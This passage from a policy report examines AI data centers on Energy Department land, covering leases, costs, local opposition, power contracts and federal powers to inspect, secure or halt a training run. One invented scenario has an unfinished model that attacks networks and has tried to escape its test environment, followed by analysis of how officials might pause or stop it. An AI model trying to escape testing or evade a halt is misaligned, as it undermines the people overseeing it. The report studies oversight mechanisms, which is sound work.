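But DOE does not control the electricity. At Oak Ridge it told bidders to negotiate their own grid connection and did not promise to upgrade any lines. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a separate federal corporation, supplies the power there, and a group of local cooperatives supplies it at Paducah. DOE therefore shares its bargaining power with the utilities.

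Federal sites also offer a lot of land under one owner, so a developer does not have to buy out dozens of neighbors. But Paducah's 785 acres are too few for the whole project. The developers want 600 acres for the data center, 200 for the gas plant and 300 for batteries, so they will have to find at least 315 acres elsewhere.

Freedom from local zoning attracts developers more than faster permits do, since Trump's July 2025 order offers much the same permitting help on private land. The Department of Energy told bidders that local zoning did not apply to its 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, though it would coordinate with local governments.

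Developers on private land in Kentucky have had a harder time. In Simpson County, a company proposing a $1.6 billion data center failed twice to get the city planning commission to approve its preliminary plan. It also sued over the county's new rules, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Simpson Fiscal Court answers data center lawsuit* (2026). Woodford County has permanently banned data centers to protect its farmland, News From The States reports. In Ohio, Lordstown has banned future data centers even though OpenAI has a project there, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

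### What a developer gives up

The tenant takes the land as it is. Both Oak Ridge tracts ban the use of groundwater because of past contamination. On the larger one, DOE must also approve any digging, and new buildings need protection against vapors from the soil. A developer that builds on the footprint of the old K-25 plant would probably have to design something that conveys the size of the original, which was a mile from end to end.

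The tenant must also get DOE's consent to its financing, wait for an environmental review and pay to remove the buildings when the lease ends. Perkins Coie questioned whether developers would find such terms commercially acceptable. The government can also be slow. DOE had expected to announce its choices for Idaho by December 19, 2025, but the site still has no known developer.

A twenty-year lease signed in 2026 would also carry political risk, because it would span five presidential elections and a new administration might want different things from its tenants. If the government breaks the lease, the courts may award compensation, but a developer would much rather have a working campus than have to sue.

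Some private sites offer similar infrastructure without a federal landlord. In Hancock County, Kentucky, the data center company TeraWulf is converting an idle aluminum smelter, a type of plant that uses enormous amounts of electricity. DOE can ask for less as more old factories like this come on the market.

### The price of land and the price of time

Assuming $50,000 an acre, as for the Oak Ridge rent, Paducah's 785 acres would be worth about $39 million, or 0.04 percent of the cost of a $100 billion project. DOE would therefore barely reduce the developers' costs by giving them the land.

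A delay would cost developers far more than the land. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that construction of the data center and power equipment would take up 30 percent of the $100 billion, and chips and other computing equipment the rest, according to West Kentucky Star's *Federal government to turn western Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*. If the developers finished the $30 billion of construction and then waited a year for a permit or a power connection, with money costing them 8 percent a year, the wait would cost $2.4 billion, about sixty times the value of the 785 acres.

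The loss would be larger if the chips had already arrived. Financing another $70 billion would add $5.6 billion a year, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. The campus would also lose $10.5 billion a year in sales, assuming that Paducah's 1.2 gigawatts of computing ran about 600,000 chips at two kilowatts each and that each chip earned $2 an hour. A delay before construction starts costs much less, because the developers have spent little, but it still postpones that income.

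Whether federal land saves time depends on who is building. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Paducah will not be faster, because DOE invited offers in November 2025 and the first halls will open in 2028 at the earliest.

Less experienced developers may still gain a lot. BloombergNEF puts the average development time at 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and 8.4 years for everyone else. Nearly all of the difference arises before construction, when developers are looking for land, power and permits. SB Energy, Brookfield and Amentum belong to the slower group, so DOE can ask more of them than it could of Microsoft.

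### Which conditions would be too expensive?

A developer will compare the cost of DOE's conditions with the advantage of the site. If a comparable private campus would sit finished but without power for six months, Paducah's head start is worth about $1.2 billion. The table gives rough costs for several conditions at Paducah. All the assumptions are illustrative.

| Condition | Assumption | Cost |
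|---|---|---|
| Model testing with CAISI | Twenty staff at $500,000 each | $10 million a year |
| Stronger protection of model weights | Extra guards, equipment and engineers | $50 million a year |
| Computing for the government | 1 percent of the chips, at $2 an hour each | $105 million a year |
| A vague right to end the lease | One percentage point more interest on $50 billion of debt | $500 million a year |
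| An approval that holds up a finished campus for three months | A quarter of the yearly cost of delay | $600 million, once |

Testing and security would together cost $1.2 billion over twenty years, about as much as the head start is worth. Because most of that spending comes years later, the developer would still gain overall. A vague termination clause would cancel out the value of the head start in less than three years, even if DOE never invoked it. DOE could therefore get testing and security powers at quite a low cost, but a power to stop the work would need narrow wording that lenders could accept.

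This calculation leaves out the AI developer, which would bear most of the cost of testing. Brookfield may badly want the Paducah site, but its customers can rent computers elsewhere. The data center should host "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If DOE's conditions put those companies off, Brookfield would lose much more than the conditions cost. DOE has the most leverage over an AI developer when computing is scarce everywhere.

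Companies' statements reveal little about which terms they would reject. DOE has described who answered its 2025 request for information, but it does not appear to have published a summary of what they asked for. The competition at Oak Ridge is better evidence. Several companies attended an online briefing in October 2025, according to Pounds, and DOE received proposals despite draft terms that let it refuse subtenants and terminate over foreign influence without appeal.

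The bids do not prove that companies would have signed, since they could still have negotiated changes. But DOE ended the process, not the companies. This suggests that DOE can reject a bidder without much harm to itself, which should help it bargain elsewhere. Threatening to reject a developer is harder at Paducah, where the Energy Secretary has already celebrated the project in front of a crowd.

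### How much AI computing could be on federal land?

Portsmouth would be far larger than any AI data center now under construction. The table compares DOE's projects with the five largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which includes data centers only once construction has started. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

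| Site | Planned IT gigawatts | Federal land? | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 8 | In part | First phase in 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.3 | No | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.9 | No | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1.8 | No | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1.6 | No | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.5 | No | 2027 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.2 | Yes, for the data center | 2031 or 2032 |
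| Savannah River, South Carolina | Perhaps 0.7 | Yes | No date given |

The Paducah figure comes from Brookfield, which lists the power for computing separately from the 1.8 gigawatts the whole campus will draw. The Savannah River figure is based on the assumption that the same proportion of that site's 1 gigawatt goes to computing.

Paducah would be about as large as today's biggest AI data center, which according to Epoch AI is Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts. But the record has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, so Paducah will probably be much smaller than the largest data centers by the time it is finished.

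The three DOE projects add up to about 10 gigawatts of IT capacity. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, most of them in the United States, total 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. If the database also covers 46 percent of the world's AI power capacity, the DOE projects would equal a little under a third of today's global total.

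Their share of future American capacity is much smaller. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 194 gigawatts of data centers by 2035, more than half of it for AI. The three DOE projects come to about 12.8 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. That is 7 percent of the total and at most 13 percent of the AI portion.

Even these figures overstate what DOE could influence as a landlord, because the federal land leased at Portsmouth so far is about an eighth of the known campus. If an eighth of the campus's computers stood on that land, the three projects would have about 4 gigawatts on federal land, or 2 percent of BloombergNEF's total. Conditions in DOE leases would cover very little of the industry unless companies voluntarily applied them at their other sites.

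Much of the planned capacity may also never be built. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute tracked more than 350 proposals for campuses of over 100 megawatts. It expects companies to build half of them and only half of those to reach their planned power, so about a quarter of the proposed capacity would end up in use. At that rate, the DOE projects would deliver about 3 gigawatts. They may do better than average because they have federal support and, at Portsmouth, a tenant for the whole campus.

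### What states and local governments can still decide

State law can still apply to a private data center on federal land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed California to require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. California could regulate the mine's environmental effects, although the court assumed that the state could not decide how federal land should be used. So a state can probably limit a data center's pollution, but a county would have trouble banning one from an Energy Department site.

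DOE's own terms leave state and local governments much of this authority. At Oak Ridge, tenants had to follow state and local laws, including building codes. DOE also expected projects at the larger tract, which is surrounded by private land, to fit the city's industrial zoning. At Paducah, the developers say that they will meet local noise rules and that local, state and federal regulators will review the water supply. Because the gas plant and batteries may stand on private land nearby, local governments may have more say over them than over the data center.

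Local governments can also collect taxes. The Oak Ridge terms required the tenant to pay any property tax on the project, and with tens of billions of dollars of equipment in one county, the revenue could be very large. States sometimes give up some of the tax revenue to attract developers. Kentucky extended a data center tax break to the whole state in 2025, though it had not approved a qualifying project by May 2026, according to Lexington Times' *As data centers move into Kentucky*.

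The utility commission may have the most leverage in Kentucky, because Paducah needs its approval for the power contract. The commission recently reviewed a contract between the same wholesale supplier, Big Rivers, and TeraWulf. Big Rivers filed the contract on April 14, 2026, and the commission suspended it in May for review, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026). At a July hearing in a local high school, residents objected to the project over electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use, WEKU (2026) reported. The commission approved the contract on August 21, just over four months after the filing.

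The commission found that TeraWulf's contract protected other customers, divided the financial risks appropriately and set fair rates, according to News From The States. TeraWulf must pay for the transmission and equipment needed to serve it and provide financial guarantees in case it cannot pay its bills (w.media, *Kentucky regulators approve 482 MW power deal for TeraWulf’s Justified Data Campus*, 2026). Paducah would use almost four times as much power, so the commission may look more closely at what would happen if that campus closed early.

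The commission could hold up the whole campus by rejecting the contract, which gives it more power over the project's start than most landlords have. But its job is to judge rates and electricity service, so while it could demand a larger deposit from Brookfield, it would have no obvious basis for demanding tests of an AI model.

### Local opposition

Critics see building on federal land as a way to bypass communities that do not want data centers. A news report excerpted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) said officials were trying to speed up AI development and "overcome growing local opposition". Dujuan Thomas, a Paducah city commissioner, replied to the petition *Keep Data Centers out of Kentucky* that the decision was federal and that he had not voted on it.

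Representative Barr rejected the criticism at the Paducah announcement, saying that nobody should force these projects on communities that don't want them and that Paducah had embraced this one. Several local institutions support it, including the city's power system and the cooperatives, but residents had no direct vote. DOE had practical reasons to choose Paducah, so its choice does not prove that it was trying to avoid local opponents. Whatever DOE's motive, the city could not have used its zoning power to keep the data center off the federal site.

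A new group, Protect McCracken County, objects that the government is proceeding without an independent study of the risks to the Ohio River, which supplies drinking water to 5 million people downstream. Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, told the Associated Press that developers must be careful about disturbing contaminated land or pumping groundwater. He also wants to make sure DOE does not bypass environmental permits and ordinary customers do not subsidize the power plants.

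Tribes can raise objections through a separate process. The National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consult them about projects that may affect places of religious or cultural importance to them. The agency does not need their consent, but objections about heritage can still change a project. At Portsmouth, SB Energy reduced its planned area after concerns about cultural sites.

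Developers can also try to win support with promises. The Portsmouth project is supposed to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, according to Axios. OpenAI has offered to negotiate an "Ohio Community Compact" with residents, officials, unions and others, and to publish an annual report on hiring, community investment, water and energy use. The public would learn roughly how heavily the campus was being used, but not what OpenAI was training there.

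### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration's main answer to worries about electricity bills is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centers are to pay for the power and infrastructure they need. The pledge is not binding (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). In July 2026 the White House extended it to several utilities, including all three that will supply Paducah, and to most Republican governors. The American Public Power Association and many public utilities have also signed.

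The Department of Energy argues that the projects will lower bills because they will produce more electricity than they use and send the rest to the grid. The surplus looks small at Paducah. The developers describe up to 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation", but 2.6 gigawatts of that is batteries, which only store electricity. The gas plant would produce 2 gigawatts at full output and the campus could use 1.8, so the campus might need power from the grid whenever a large generating unit was down for repairs.

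The timing is a bigger problem. If the data center opens in 2028 and the gas plant in 2032, the campus will depend on other power plants for up to four years. Batteries can help during the busiest hours, but they still need power to charge. If the region has little power to spare, the extra demand could push up prices for everyone, even if Brookfield pays its own bill in full.

A Kentucky bill would have required data centers to pay for their own grid upgrades. It passed the state House 90 to 8 but died in the Senate. The power contract is therefore the best remaining place to make the promise enforceable, and the utility commission can refuse to approve the contract until its terms cover the years before the gas plant opens.

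## Could the government inspect, secure or halt a training run on its land?

Officials could probably get into a data hall on leased federal land within hours. They would need the AI developer's cooperation or a court order to examine the model inside, and evicting the tenant could take longer than the training run. Most of the government's other powers over AI companies apply equally on private land.

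Suppose an American company has leased land from DOE on the Oak Ridge terms and built a data center with 500,000 chips, which draw about one gigawatt of IT power. The company rents the whole building to an AI developer, which is training a new model there and has no contract with DOE. At $2 per chip per hour, a day of computing is worth $24 million. The three cases below are invented, and a final lease could differ from the drafts.

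### Officials believe the model is dangerous

An employee of the developer might tell DOE that the unfinished model can break into well-defended computer networks and has tried to escape its test environment. This scenario is plausible. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature does not excuse the company, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

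In an emergency, DOE's staff can enter the property immediately, but they cannot judge the model's abilities by looking at the hardware. The weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips. Evaluators normally work from a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights that the training software saves at regular intervals. They load it onto a separate group of chips and give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. This can take days or weeks. The Oak Ridge terms give DOE no right to the checkpoint, or to the developer's software and passwords, which evaluators also need.

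Under the rules for entry, an official could check the locks but probably could not unplug the server racks, because that would conflict with the tenant's permitted use.

The Department of Energy has the right to add to the security plan when it finds a new risk. It could argue that a model that attacks networks is such a risk and demand a pause. The demand would go to the lessee, which controls the electricity and cooling but not the software. The lessee could shut off the power within minutes, though this might breach its contract with the developer. It would more likely pass the demand on to the developer and wait for an answer.

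A developer that shared DOE's concern could pause the run itself and later resume from the last checkpoint. A week's pause would cost about $168 million in unused computing. If the developer refused, DOE could try to end the ground lease, which would involve several steps:

1. DOE tells the lessee that it has found a significant risk and demands a remedy. This could take a few days.
2. The lessee and its lenders get time to fix the problem, if the final lease provides for it. Commercial leases often allow 30 days or more.
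3. DOE ends the lease and orders the lessee to leave.
4. If the lessee stays, the government sues to remove it. A judge could order a temporary halt within days if the danger seemed immediate, but a contested eviction could take months.

The training run might finish first, or the developer could copy the latest checkpoint to another data center and continue there. The lessee would lose its building and the lenders their collateral, while the developer would lose time and a place to work.

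The government might owe damages if a court found that DOE had no right to terminate. The campus would have cost tens of billions of dollars, and officials would have to decide before testing the model. DOE might therefore hesitate to terminate even after a credible warning.

The government could also pay the tenant to leave. In 2026, the Interior Department paid four groups of offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine federal lease areas, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. The money came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for settling legal claims against the government, so Interior did not have to ask Congress for it. Seven states have sued, arguing among other things that the payments violate the law governing the fund.

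Latitude Media warns that a future administration could use the same method on data centers. It also notes that the offshore leasing law has a formula for compensating tenants but DOE's leasing laws do not, so the cost of ending a DOE lease is harder to predict. A buyout requires the tenant's agreement, and the owner of a working AI campus would want far more money than the owner of an unbuilt wind farm.

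### Officials suspect a foreign service is stealing the weights

In the second case, the FBI warns DOE that a foreign intelligence service may be copying the developer's weights. The lease is more useful here because DOE wrote many of its terms to control foreign influence.

DOE would have to act quickly to stop a thief from copying a model's weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. A thief who used a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need just under two days.

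DOE can demand new protections, such as limits on outgoing data, and can require the lessee to exclude a person or company from the project. If DOE suspected a technician who maintained the cooling system, a cooperative lessee could lock them out the same day.

The tenant cannot appeal DOE's findings about foreign influence. The Oak Ridge terms have no such rule for other security risks, so DOE would be in a stronger position ending the lease over a hostile investor than over a dangerous model. But ending the lease would punish the victims of the theft and leave the foreign service with its copy.

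A thief may steal a model's weights without accessing the leased site, because developers often keep copies in several places and some employees can reach them from the company's offices. DOE has no rights as a landlord at those other locations. Even at the leased site, its right to monitor security does not specify access to network logs, which could reveal a large data transfer. The developer could refuse to hand over its logs unless its own contract required it to.

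The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to search the servers and copy the logs, whether the data center is on federal or private land. It may prefer to watch the intruder quietly before anyone blocks the connection. A formal demand under the lease could alert the intruder, so DOE would need to coordinate with the FBI before using its powers.

Most protective measures would be cheap compared with the value of the model. Taking the whole cluster offline would be the big expense, at $24 million a day.

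### The government wants a tenth of the computing

In the third case, a cyberattack is spreading through hospitals and power companies, and the government wants 50,000 chips for a month to find and repair the software flaws. A month's use of the chips would cost $72 million at market prices.

The lease gives DOE no right to the chips unless the tenant has agreed to supply computing. Without such an agreement, DOE would have to negotiate with the developer, which controls all the chips. Threatening to end the lease would not help much, because the owner of the chips could probably take them away.

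A willing developer could free the chips within hours by saving a checkpoint, stopping the run and restarting it on the other 450,000 chips. The remaining work would take about 11 percent longer. Chips used to answer customers' questions would be easier to reassign, although some customers would lose service.

The government would still need software and people who could use the machines. It could not put classified data on them without security approval, which could take longer than the emergency lasted. It might get help sooner by asking the developer to run its best model on the problem.

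### Legal powers that apply anywhere

The Defense Production Act is the government's clearest route to the 50,000 chips. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to put military needs ahead of other orders. The act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of national defense includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a priority order, but an agency can shorten this to hours in an emergency. The government pays for the order, and the act protects the company from liability to other customers for delays the order causes.

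A company can generally reject a priority order for a service it does not provide. A cloud company that rents out chips would struggle to use this defense, but a developer that trains only its own models might succeed. The government could then try an allocation order, which is stronger and rarely used. Such an order can require a company to stop one activity or divert its facilities to another.

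An allocation order is also the closest thing in the act to a power to stop a training run. The government would have a better legal argument if it needed the chips for defense work than if it only wanted them to sit idle, because the act's purpose is to supply national defense. Using an allocation order to stop a training run would be new, and a developer would almost certainly challenge the order.

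The government can also use the act to learn about AI models. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require developers to report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, wherever the data center stood. Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. A later president could try to restore the requirement if Congress has kept the act in force. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and an extension passed in 2018 ran until September 30, 2025.

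Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run, or order changes in the delivery of electricity, during a shortage or similar emergency. In 2025, DOE used this power to keep aging coal plants open. DOE could also use it to send electricity to other customers when the grid was short, which might force a data center to slow down. Section 202(c) would be a poor basis for shutting down a dangerous model, because such a model does not create an electricity shortage.

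Section 215A covers threats to the grid itself, such as cyberattacks and physical attacks. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can, without a hearing, give orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. The orders last up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew them. If the model in the first case was attacking the grid, DOE could argue that the campus was a "user" and order it to disconnect. Section 215A would not apply if the model was instead helping someone design a biological weapon.

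Cutting the power would also be a crude way to control a model. Batteries and generators might keep part of the campus running, and the developer would still have its checkpoints.

Export controls apply to chips, software and technical information that leave the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. These rules could help prosecutors punish an employee who passed technology to a foreign intelligence service, but they would not physically stop the theft. The Biden administration also wrote a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though it would not have required a license to train a model in Ohio. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

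### Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order

CAISI depends on agreements with developers to test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements apply wherever the companies train, but they probably do not let the government compel access. Even testing before release can come after training has finished.

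CAISI also has few resources. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for roughly the twenty-person testing team assumed in the Paducah cost estimate. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others expect the White House connection to bring it more influence and money.

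On June 2, 2026, President Trump created a second voluntary route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military networks, uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

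An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days. The administration abandoned it two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

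Under section 3(c) of the final order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit to develop or release a model. This prevents agencies from using the section as their legal basis for licensing, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that Defense One described. Another provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. DOE could still negotiate a testing clause in a lease, although the administration's stated opposition to licensing makes a strict one less likely.

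The framework would help only somewhat with the dangerous model. A developer can ask the government to assess a model during development but does not have to. The classified test covers cyber capabilities and might not detect a biological danger. The order also gives the Department of Energy no named role in designing the framework, even though the department is becoming a landlord to AI data centers.

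Officials finished the framework on August 3, two days after the order's deadline, but did not release it or say when testing would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since publishing them could help developers train for the test or attackers learn from it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the basic procedure, which outsiders would need to see to judge whether the government can act on a bad result.

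The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently before agencies make the final decision. This would take longer, but those centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

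Voluntary testing may still become hard to refuse. In *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, Austin and Barsky (2026) expect customers, policymakers and business partners to press developers to take part. That pressure will probably work best on companies that sell to the government. It may not stop a company that has already spent billions on a training run and believes its rivals are close behind.

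In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. The controls include monitoring what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reported no way to enforce it. If the companies carry it out, their monitoring could detect a dangerous model earlier than a landlord's inspection would.

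### AI data centers as critical defense facilities

Executive Order 14299 is the closest the administration has come to giving AI data centers at DOE sites a special legal status. Trump signed it on May 23, 2025, mainly to promote advanced nuclear reactors. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), as the order is titled, tells the Secretary of Energy to "initiate the process for designating" AI data centers as critical defense facilities, where appropriate, but does not designate any itself.

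The order covers data centers at DOE facilities or "operated in coordination with" them, so it could include the halls on private land at Portsmouth. It also allows DOE to designate only part of a data center, which means an operator might have one building with the special status and another without it.

Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, a facility qualifies for this status if it is critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. A data center running military models would meet the first requirement more easily than one running a chatbot for customers. A campus that generated all its own power might not meet the second.

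The order also tells agencies to treat the electrical infrastructure these data centers need as "defense critical electric infrastructure", as far as the law allows. Under section 215A, that term excludes equipment owned or operated by the facility's owner or operator. The term could cover AEP's lines to Portsmouth but not a power plant belonging to the data center's owner. The president cannot remove this limit by executive order.

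Formally designating a data center as critical to national defense would help DOE protect the facility's power supply during an attack on the grid. The designation would not let DOE test models, protect weights or take computing time, and it might make officials more reluctant to switch the campus off. The data center's owner or operator would have to pay the extra costs of emergency measures that its outside power suppliers took.

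It is unclear whether DOE has designated any AI data center as a critical defense facility. The order sets no deadline for designations, and DOE could keep one confidential for security reasons. The order's 90-day deadline applies to sites for advanced reactors, although ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025) reported that DOE might name a first data center site in that time. Choosing a data center site is also a separate decision from designating it, so DOE's selection of Paducah does not show that the campus has the status.

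### What does federal land add?

The table compares the government's general powers with what it would gain from a lease on the Oak Ridge terms.

| Case | Powers that apply on any land | What the lease adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Voluntary testing; a search warrant if there is evidence of a crime; possibly an allocation order | Quick entry to the property and a basis for asking the lessee to arrange a pause |
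| Theft of weights | FBI investigation, warrants and prosecution | Continuing checks on foreign ties and the power to exclude people or companies |
| A tenth of the computing | A priority order, if the company provides that service | Nothing, unless the tenant has agreed to supply computing |

Security is the best argument that federal land adds a lot. DOE has its own intelligence and counterintelligence office and long experience of protecting nuclear secrets. At a guarded site such as Savannah River, the company could coordinate with security staff who already watch for foreign spies. DOE could keep checking investors and equipment suppliers for decades, without waiting for evidence of a crime. It would also know whom to call in an emergency and could practice the response with the company in advance.

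If the developer agrees, a lease can also require things that no general federal statute does, such as giving evaluators a checkpoint every month or pausing the run if a model fails a test. The government could enforce those terms at the site without persuading Congress to regulate the whole industry. The lease would need to specify who decides that a model is dangerous and how quickly the run must stop.

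There is a case that owning the land adds little to the government's control. DOE's Oak Ridge drafts do not require model testing, and the offered tracts had no security protocols of their own. Guards trained to protect plutonium would do little to stop a hacker from stealing model weights through an employee's account in California. Most of the government's strongest tools, including warrants and priority orders, also work just as well on private land.

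A standing relationship can also make the government slower to act. DOE wants its land programs to succeed, and at Portsmouth the government may earn money from the power plants that supply the campus. Officials who had promoted a project might be reluctant to believe a warning about it. A regulator with no financial interest in the site would have less reason to delay.

Based on the terms known so far, the second argument is stronger on inspecting or halting a training run. Federal land helps most against foreign spies. It would help much more with a dangerous model if DOE signed a direct agreement with the developer covering checkpoints, testing and a temporary pause. DOE has not announced such an agreement for any of its sites.

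## How does a lease compare with stronger forms of public control?

The government would get the most control for its money by adding security and testing conditions to its ground leases, though these would bind only companies that want federal land. It could choose what a cluster trains only by owning the cluster or paying for the training, which would cost billions of dollars.

Three arrangements give the government more control than a lease. It can take a share in a company, as it did with Intel in 2025, or a veto, as it did with US Steel the same year. It can own a laboratory and hire a contractor to run it, as at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Congress can also make the government the only lawful owner of frontier clusters, as it did with nuclear material in 1946.

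| Form of control | Cost to the public | See | Secure | Use | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground lease, as in the Oak Ridge drafts | Very little; the tenant pays rent | Buildings, equipment and investors | A security plan negotiated with the lessee | Only if the tenant offers computing | Only by ending the lease |
| Lease with conditions | Staff to check compliance, plus any loans offered in return | Model tests, if the lease requires them | Set standards that cover model weights | Access to models, if the lease requires it | A pause after a failed test, if lenders accept the clause |
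| Share or veto in a company | Nothing for US Steel; $8.9 billion for Intel | What a government-appointed director learns | Only decisions on the veto list | None | Any decision on the veto list, wherever the company trains |
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | About $100 billion for a campus the size of Paducah | Everything run there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State ownership of all frontier clusters | Probably hundreds of billions in compensation, plus running costs | Every frontier cluster in the country | Yes | Yes | Yes |

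### A lease with conditions

IFP wants the government to help companies in exchange for their meeting security standards, including the top level of the Defense Department's security certification for contractors, FedRAMP's high-impact rules for cloud services, and federal standards for hardware that handles sensitive data. IFP concedes that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to advise data center operators, help screen their staff, protect shipments of chips and stage test attacks. Companies would accept the conditions more readily because they could not buy some of this help elsewhere.

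A lease also needs a security standard that both DOE and the tenant can check. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. DOE could require level 3 when the first data hall opens and a higher level once the tenant trains more dangerous models.

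RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a level 5 design for data centers that run finished models. It includes devices that let data travel in only one direction. A training cluster would probably be harder to isolate, because researchers keep changing the code and checking the results.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted security guidance for AI data centers that a lease could cite. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft divides responsibility among data center operators, their tenants and the owners of the models, but concentrates on the operators. That focus would suit a site where the lessee runs everything. At Portsmouth, where OpenAI will run the computers, DOE would need to write more of the tenant's duties itself.

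Someone also has to check that the tenant complies. RAND describes several models, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a federal program that authorizes developers to serve the government, and an industry group that certifies its members. DOE could accept a certificate from one of these instead of building its own inspection team. An industry group would cost taxpayers the least, but its members would have an interest in lenient rules.

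The argument for conditions has four premises:

1. Sites with quick access to power are scarce, and the government controls some of them.
2. If a foreign government steals a frontier model, the public bears much of the harm.
3. Developers spend too little on preventing theft, because a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind its rivals.
4. A government that lends out a scarce public asset may ask for something in return.

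IFP argues that the government should therefore ask its tenants for better security, and Biden's dropped lease terms rested on a similar bargain. The first premise of this argument is the most doubtful. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) observes that a federal site removes one bottleneck but leaves the developer to arrange the environmental review, power, financing and construction.

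Opponents answer that conditions slow construction and push clusters onto private land or abroad. The Trump White House has made this argument about federal rules in general. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a think tank's advice to DOE, warned that energy and permitting bottlenecks would increasingly lead companies to build abroad, and urged DOE to make its land attractive to them. CNAS was not arguing against security terms, but if federal land has to compete for tenants, each added condition makes it a little less attractive, and the government gets no commitments from a developer that builds elsewhere.

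In response, IFP proposes that the government offer help that developers cannot get elsewhere, and only to companies that accept the conditions. Large data centers can already get much of the permitting help on private land, so the government would now have to offer loans, power or intelligence support instead.

IFP also wants zones that eventually hold tens to hundreds of gigawatts, enough for their rules to shape the industry. DOE's current projects are far too small for that.

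### Conditions in Congress

Congress has considered several conditions for data centers on federal land, mostly for those on military bases. None of these conditions concern AI models, and Congress does not appear to have considered a bill that would require DOE's leases to include model testing or protection of model weights.

The most detailed proposal is the amendment Garamendi offered to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Before the Defense Department could agree to a commercial data center, it would have to tell Congress which military programs would use the computers and what limits applied to commercial work. It would also have to assess foreign-made hardware and software, set security requirements for staff, and certify that the military would not need the land for 50 years. The department would then have to report each year on security incidents and on whether it was considering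 a "kick out" clause to remove a data center that had become an unacceptable risk.

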